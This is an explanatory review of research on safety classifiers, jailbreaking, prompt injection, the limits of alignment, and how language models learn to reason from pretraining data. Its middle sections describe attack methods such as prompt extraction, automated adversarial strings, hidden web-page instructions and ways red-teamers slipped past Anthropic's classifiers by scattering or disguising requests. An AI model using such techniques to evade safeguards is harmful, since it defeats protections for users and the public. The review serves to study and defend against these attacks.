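The team tested the method on 15 labelling tasks. Five involved offensive messages in dialogue, and seven used comments from the *Globe and Mail* news site, with labels such as hostile or sarcastic. For the other three, they wrote 150 answers to questions on controversial topics and labelled whether each was neutral, was well explained and covered several perspectives. The baselines included Perspective API, PaLM with up to 12 labelled examples in its prompt, and earlier BERT classifiers fine-tuned on full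 training sets (24,000 messages for the dialogue tasks). The table shows the ten tasks that have a BERT score, with F1 for the dialogue tasks and AUC for the comments.

| Task | BERT, full training set | PaLM, examples in prompt | PaLM, tuned on 80 | PaLM, tuned on 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive message, ordinary | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Offensive message, written to fool a classifier | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
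| Offensive message at the end of a conversation | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Antagonistic comment | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Condescending comment | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Dismissive comment | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Generalizing comment | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Hostile comment | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Sarcastic comment | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Unhealthy comment overall | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

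The paper's main claim is that as few as 80 examples can achieve state-of-the-art performance. That holds for about half of these ten tasks. With 80 examples, PaLM beat BERT on five, tied on one and did worse on four, while with 2,000 it beat BERT on all ten. Ten examples were enough for generalizing and sarcastic comments, but ordinary offensive messages took 100. On the 150 written answers, PaLM's performance with 80 examples roughly matched the level of agreement between human annotators, though that left at most 70 answers for testing.

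The result also depends on a very large model, T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters. On the messages written to fool a classifier, it scored an F1 of 0.18 with 80 examples and 0.91 with 2,000. With 80 examples, it did little better than guessing on most of the comment labels.

Besides the 80 training examples, the team used 500 labelled examples in the dialogue and comment tasks to choose which version of the vectors to keep. They also made half of each training set positive, although only 2.1% of the news comments in the training data were generalizing. Someone labelling comments at random would have to read about 1,900 to find the 40 positive ones. But a moderator could write examples instead, and even 580 labels are far fewer than 24,000, so the practical argument still holds. Google's *Showcasing Agile Safety Classifiers with Gemma*, a tutorial based on the paper, says the method needs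 "only a few hundred training examples", which is a fairer summary than 80.

Mozes and colleagues warn that a dataset written by one person may carry that person's biases, and they expect poor results in a language the model did not learn in pretraining. They did not attack their own classifiers, which is surprising given Mozes's earlier work. The messages written to fool a classifier targeted an older one. In 2022 Yang and Liu had found that prefix-tuning, a close relative of prompt-tuning, was vulnerable to adversarial examples.

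Google has since adopted the approach for its smaller open models, Gemma, using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights. Google's *Agile Classifiers* reports an F1 of 0.80 with 200 examples from the hate speech dataset ETHOS, and 0.84 with 800.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Newer models can often do without the labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that classify content by reasoning about how a written policy applies to it. To change the policy, a moderator only has to edit the text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) added ready-made policies in this format.

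The models do well for their size. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 of 82.9% for the larger one on OpenAI's moderation dataset, against 79.8% for the much more general gpt-5-thinking. The larger model scored slightly lower than gpt-5-thinking on a public set of chatbot queries. OpenAI also says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat it, and that reasoning about every post takes a lot of time and computing. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computing.

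Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared written policies with past decisions as guidance for models moderating posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, the best model had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with past decisions, but using past decisions cost about three times as much. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. These figures are imprecise because the researchers judged only 27 of the random posts harmful. Llama Guard, a safety classifier trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14, while the general model underlying it scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap. This supports the 2023 argument against fixed classifiers, although written instructions now do some of what Mozes and colleagues had proposed using small datasets for.

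### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The survey discusses two vulnerabilities. Prompt injection means using text to reveal or override the instructions a developer has given a model. These instructions usually sit in a hidden "system prompt" before the user's message. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model produces something its safety training should prevent. It does not require knowing or changing the system prompt.

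Prompt extraction and jailbreaking both worked well in 2023. Zhang and Ippolito extracted hidden prompts from three models with success rates above 60%. Shen and colleagues collected 666 jailbreak prompts from online communities over six months and found that three moderation filters only marginally reduced their success. Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings that jailbroke two open models, and many of these strings also worked on closed models such as GPT-4. The method resembles word-level attacks on classifiers, except that the strings can be gibberish.

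Wei and colleagues (2023) proposed two causes. One, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe. An attacker can write a request in which the first two goals favour an answer that safety training would forbid. The other, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers far more languages, formats and styles than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without recognising that it should refuse. They concluded that making models bigger would not solve either problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

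In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the model. Greshake and colleagues (2023) showed that someone can hide instructions in a web page, which a model then reads and follows while helping a user. The victim is that user, who has asked for nothing improper. The attack works because the model doesn't reliably separate its user's instructions from the text it is reading. It fits the survey's loop less well than jailbreaking does, because it can succeed against a model with no safeguards to defeat.

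### Can any safeguard be complete?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that training which makes a bad behaviour rare, but doesn't remove it, always leaves a prompt that can bring it out. They treat the model's probability distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

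Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt, and safety training makes it small. After a prompt s, that weight becomes

αP₋(s) / (αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)).

An attacker therefore wants text that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊. Suppose each sentence of such text multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by e^β on average. The odds then grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and however small α is, they eventually overwhelm it. To bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the ill-behaved part's, the theorem guarantees a prompt of this many sentences:

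(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on LLaMA models that log 1/α is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20. If log 1/α is 20, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about 2.4, so three sentences are enough to bring out behaviour with an initial weight of about two in a billion. Making that weight a thousand times smaller would add only 0.7 of a sentence.

The proof assumes that the ill-behaved part stays bad whatever the prompt, and that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text gets. It also assumes that the model's weights are fixed and that the attacker can submit a prompt as long as the formula requires. The proof builds the prompt by sampling from P₋, which no real attacker can isolate. In their experiments, the researchers replaced P₋ with a model fine-tuned to misbehave, and its prompts misaligned Llama 2 within a few sentences. But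 the behaviours were traits such as low agreeableness, which are very different from detailed help with a weapon.

None of this rules out useful protection. The theorem proves that a prompt exists, but not that a criminal could easily find it. It also covers only the model, not a separate classifier that blocks the prompt or the answer, or a company that bans the account. Wolf and colleagues suggest limiting prompt length as a possible guardrail, though given the numbers above, the limit would have to be uselessly short. Their theory also covers returning the best of several answers. With 16 answers, the prompt length that guarantees success grows by less than a third of a sentence. Yet Ganguli's crowdworkers found that kind of model especially hard to attack, which suggests that what an ideal attacker could do is a poor guide to what real attackers manage.

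### Guarding chatbots in 2025 and 2026

Laboratories now put much of their effort into separate classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version. Its developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and have a language model generate training examples from it. They then translate and paraphrase those examples and add known jailbreak techniques to counter mismatched generalization. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

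Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons. However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unprotected model. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and required 23.7% more computation, but the evidence for this version came from automated tests rather than human attacks.

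*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further attacks found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the earlier design across 695,000 attempts. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless text, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent when read alone. The new system therefore reads each answer together with the request. To save money, it first uses a probe, a very small classifier that reads the LLM's internal activations, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

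In 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is strong evidence that the system resists attack, though an intermediate version had passed a similar test before outside experts broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort. Two of the disguises also made the model's answers worse, reducing Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

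Google DeepMind reached a similar design for detecting hacking requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could classify requests as well as a full language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost to run. Combining the two worked better still, with the probe passing its uncertain cases (about 8%) to the larger model. Google now uses such probes in Gemini. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them, and the paper says its methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

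### Restricted release

A developer can also restrict who uses a model, a measure not among the survey's seven. In April 2026 Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws did jump, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

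Restricting access works even if every filter is imperfect, because people without access can't use a jailbreak. But it also shuts out nearly all legitimate users, and it helps only until competitors catch up. In June 2026, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Those safeguards again depend on recognising which requests are dangerous.

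## What did the 2024 study find about how models learn to reason?

Language models solve many mathematical problems correctly, but their training data is so large that it may well include a test question or its solution. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned a method or is repeating something it has seen. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) investigated this question by examining the training data. Laura Ruis of UCL led the study, and Mozes was the second of its ten authors. The ICLR conference published it in 2025.

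The team asked which pretraining documents made two models more likely to give the answers they did. If a model retrieves its answers, a few documents containing those answers should matter most, and each question should depend on different ones. If it applies a general method, the same documents should each have a small influence on every question that needs that method. The team concluded that on simple mathematics the models relied on procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to carry out a method, such as computing a slope.

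### Influence functions

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the two models, but this is impractical for millions of documents. An influence function instead uses the finished model to estimate how it would change if one document counted slightly more or less in training.

Let θ be the model's parameters (its weights) and L(x, θ) its loss on document x, which is lower the better the model predicts the text. Training looks for the θ with the smallest average loss over all documents. At that point the gradient of the average loss, written ∇ and meaning its slope in every parameter, is zero. Now give document x a small extra weight ε. The best parameters shift by some amount Δθ, and for the gradient to be zero again,

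H Δθ + ε∇L(x, θ) ≈ 0, so Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(x, θ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply the gradient changes as the parameters move, and so how far one document can pull them. Let f(θ) be the log-probability of the completion, the text the model wrote in reply to a question. The shift changes f by about ∇f(θ)ᵀΔθ, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number. Dividing by ε gives the influence of x:

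−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

A positive score means that more weight on the document would make the completion more probable, and a negative score means it would make it less probable. Take an invented model with one parameter, where ∇f = 2, ∇L = −3 and H = 4. Raising the parameter makes both the completion and the document more probable, and the score is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. (The paper describes f as a loss, which would reverse the signs, but treats positive scores as gains in log-probability, as here.)

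For 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. The team therefore used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues had made this method workable for models of up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices, one from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the scale along the main directions. Ruis and colleagues still had to estimate about 70 billion numbers for the smaller model and 320 billion for the larger. They also added their own shortcuts. On a small test model, scores computed with and without these shortcuts had a correlation of 0.93.

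Long completions would tend to get larger scores because they contain more text to affect. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each score by the completion's information, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the completion and the unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. For example, if a document scores 0.8 for both a short factual answer of 4 nats and a worked solution of 20 nats, its influence is 0.2 per nat on the answer and 0.04 per nat on the solution.

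### The models, documents and questions

The two models came from Cohere's Command R series and shared the same pretraining data. They had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (7B and 35B). The team sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens, by taking six from every training batch. They then scored every document against 100 questions for each model.

Forty of these were reasoning questions. Both models got the same 20 questions about slopes. The 7B model also got 20 on two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the 35B got 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose kinds of problem that the model solved at least 80% of the time. Another 40 asked for facts, and the model got half of them wrong. The last 20 were controls that looked like the others but contained their own answers, for example "The slope of the line is -22. What is the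 slope of the line?"

In one question, the 7B model had to find the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47). It computed 74 − 93 = −19 and 47 − 28 = 19, then simplified the slope to 1/−1. Its output next described multiplying by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line", which would have given 1, but the answer it gave was −1, which is correct. A model that was retrieving answers would depend on documents containing calculations such as 47 − 28 = 19, whereas one using a general method would depend on documents that show how to divide the change in y by the change in x, whatever the numbers.

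### What the influential documents contained

Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%, using keywords, a larger Cohere model and manual checks. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model, whose questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer if its steps were spread over several documents. Even so, they found only two answers for the 7B model and none for the 35B model.

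The influential documents often showed a method instead. A document explaining how to compute a slope, in code or equations, was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions for the 7B model and all 20 for the 35B model. One was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line from two points. A page of exercises on the order of operations reached the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

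If the same documents help with every slope question, a document's score on one should predict its score on another. For the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope questions and 0.06 between two factual questions. The team also counted how many of the 190 question pairs within each task had a correlation higher than the task's highest with any non-reasoning question. For slopes, 138 pairs did in the 35B model and 120 in the 7B. For arithmetic, 84 pairs did, but for linear equations only 34 did, and the team attributed the correlation there mainly to superficial similarities.

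Individual documents also usually had less influence per nat on reasoning than on factual answers, and this influence varied less from question to question. Both differences were larger for the 35B model. This is consistent with the models learning a method from many sources, so that the results depend little on which of those sources are in the sample.

Code was also prominent among the influential documents. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were 50 times as common among the 50 most influential documents for reasoning questions as in the training data for the 7B model, and 62 times as common for the 35B. Further down the ranking, other code was about twice as common as expected. But code was just as over-represented among the documents that made the completions less probable, and it was also over-represented for the reasoning controls. The study therefore shows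 that code has a large effect on these completions, but not that it teaches models to reason.

For the 35B model, the top documents unexpectedly held a larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. If the model draws on many documents to reason, their influence should be spread widely. The authors suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence on factual answers over more documents. They also consider noise, and there is some reason to suspect it, since the top document for the slope question with the most concentrated influence was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946.

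### Could the results mean something else?

The control questions rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that slope questions share documents because they all contain the word "slope". The example control above had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope questions. But layout clearly matters. Two slope solutions that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89, while two with the same answer but different line breaks had 0.55. The controls don't fully test the effect of layout, since most of their completions had no series of steps to lay out. A better control would have copied a solution's layout without needing any calculation.

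A related problem is that the scores cover the whole completion, and much of a slope solution is standard wording and formulas. Documents about slopes would make that wording more probable, but it is less clear whether they also help the model work out that 47 − 28 is 19. The researchers noticed that the specific numbers hardly affected the correlations, and suggest that the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, may determine the numbers. EK-FAC is not properly defined for attention, so the study covered only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

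To check that high scores identify documents that matter, the team fine-tuned a different 7B model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic. They then removed the 2,000 most influential examples and trained it again. Accuracy was 0.38, compared with 0.57 after removing 2,000 at random. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy was 0.74 after removing the 2,500 most influential of 10,000 examples, compared with 0.81 after removing 2,500 at random. These results concern only fine-tuning data, and the same test on pretraining data would have taken too much compute. Removing the examples ranked highest by TracIn, a method that leaves out the Hessian and needs much less compute, lowered accuracy on DROP to 0.43, so most of the effect did not depend on EK-FAC.

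The authors also discuss the possibility that the models may retrieve their solutions after all, but from documents so rare that the sample missed them. This would reverse their conclusion. They reply mainly that some answers were in the sample and still had little influence. The table shows how many documents they found with the answer to a factual question or to a single step of a reasoning question, and how many of these were in the top 0.02%.

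| Model and question type | Documents with an answer | In the top 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, factual | 73 | 35 |
| 7B, reasoning step | 43 | 9 |
| 35B, factual | 17 | 15 |
| 35B, reasoning step | 7 | 4 |

The researchers searched the top of the ranking more thoroughly than the rest, so all the shares in the last column are probably too high. The contrast is still clear for the 7B model, and it would be strange if subtracting small numbers depended on rare documents. This argument is weak for the 35B model, because there were only seven such documents and four of them ranked near the top. No complete answer was influential for the 35B, but that may be mostly because the sample contained hardly any. The shared influence across slope questions is better evidence for that model.

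The conclusions apply to three kinds of simple mathematics, and the study found no sign that documents helpful for one kind also helped with another. It also did not examine the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models generated the completions.

### How reliable are influence functions?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that they mostly do not. They fine-tuned two 7B models on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples and tried to trace harmful replies back to the harmful examples. When these made up 8% of the data, influence functions ranked a harmful example first in at most 21% of cases, while comparing the model's internal representations did so in at least 96%. On a set of arithmetic problems, however, the same influence functions picked an example of the right type at least 94% of the time. The study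 used approximations that needed less computation than EK-FAC, and it did not cover pretraining data.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contain some property, such as a grammatical construction, to confirm that the models learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions picked out the same sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that Ruis's team had not made this check, so a document about slopes could rank highly because of some other feature it shares with the question.

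Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that rankings can also depend on chance differences between training runs. They studied small models learning arithmetic, using another method that follows a text's effect through successive training steps. Rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to a second run with a different random seed (correlations of at most 0.09), but the kinds of text that mattered most did. Ruis and colleagues had similarly found an average correlation of only 0.02 between the two Cohere models' scores on the same questions. Their findings about kinds of documents are therefore probably more reliable than any list of individual documents.

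### Procedures as training data

If models learn methods from documents that demonstrate them, developers could focus on collecting such documents instead of trying to cover every possible problem. Testing this would require changing the pretraining data, which the 2024 study did not do.

Lee and colleagues used a model of 152 million parameters. Its arithmetic data came in four forms: worked examples in a fixed format, the same calculations written as ordinary sentences, the same calculations written as code, and single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176. They removed one form at a time partway through training and tested the model on 200 problems that combined operations in an order absent from its training data.

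| Removed from training | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Calculations in sentences | 144 |
| Calculations in code | 139 |
| Single facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

Worked examples were essential, which supports the idea that models learn methods from demonstrations. But the test problems used the same format as the worked examples, and sentences and code showing the same steps were nearly useless. At least in a small model, learning seems tied to the form in which the method appears, which is a reason for caution about the prominence of code in the Cohere models. The 2026 study *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* was more favourable to code, finding that models fine-tuned on invented algorithms in Python could apply them in other programming languages.

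Models can also learn a method from a description, without demonstrations. In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), Cook, Sapora and colleagues, including Ruis, trained models on instructions such as a program's source code. The models could then carry out the instructions, though less reliably than when given them in the prompt.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses "procedural data" in a different sense, to mean the output of simple algorithms, such as sorted lists, with no explanation of the algorithm and no ordinary language. Training first on an amount equal to 0.1–0.3% of the main training data improved models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. It also let smaller models reach the same loss with 45% less ordinary text. In tests on algorithmic tasks, shuffling the sequences removed the benefit, so the benefit came from their structure. These results show that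 practice with abstract patterns can transfer to very different text, but not that documents explaining slopes do the same.

Models still need facts as well as methods. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived the best balance between single facts and chains of reasoning for a simplified model, and found that single facts should get more weight as the chains get longer.

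### Learning from mistakes in a prompt

Mozes also studied how models learn from examples in a prompt, without changes to their weights. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, published at EMNLP as *No Need for Explanations*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model needs to be told why an answer is wrong to learn from it. They gave seven models eight solved mathematics problems in one of three versions: with correct answers only, with a wrong answer added to each, or with a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake added to each.

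Prompts that included wrong answers without explanations worked best. They beat prompts with only correct answers in 85% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, and prompts that included explanations in 88%. The gains were modest when models had to solve new problems, at 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points, and one model, Command R, solved fewer of the easier problems than with correct answers alone. The longer prompts did not account for the gains, because adding six more correct examples usually helped less. Human raters gave similar scores to the models' own accounts of mistakes whether or not the prompt had included explanations (1.01 and 0.98 out of 2). GPT-4 wrote the explanations in the prompts, so better ones might still help.

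### Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning

The Cohere models had only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. Developers now often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is trained to make its successful attempts more likely. If this teaches the model methods it didn't learn in pretraining, the pretraining documents explain less of how it reasons.

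Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found evidence that reinforcement learning mostly does not give models new reasoning abilities. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when k was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The base models could therefore already find the solutions, but less often.

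That measure gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning, like the 7B model's slope of −1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* proposes counting an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct, and argues that the training does improve reasoning on this measure.

An experiment with an artificial language supports a position between these two. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the researchers controlled everything the model saw in pretraining and found that reinforcement learning built new strategies by combining steps the model could already perform weakly. This required pretraining that showed the model the basic rules organised into procedures, not just the rules alone.
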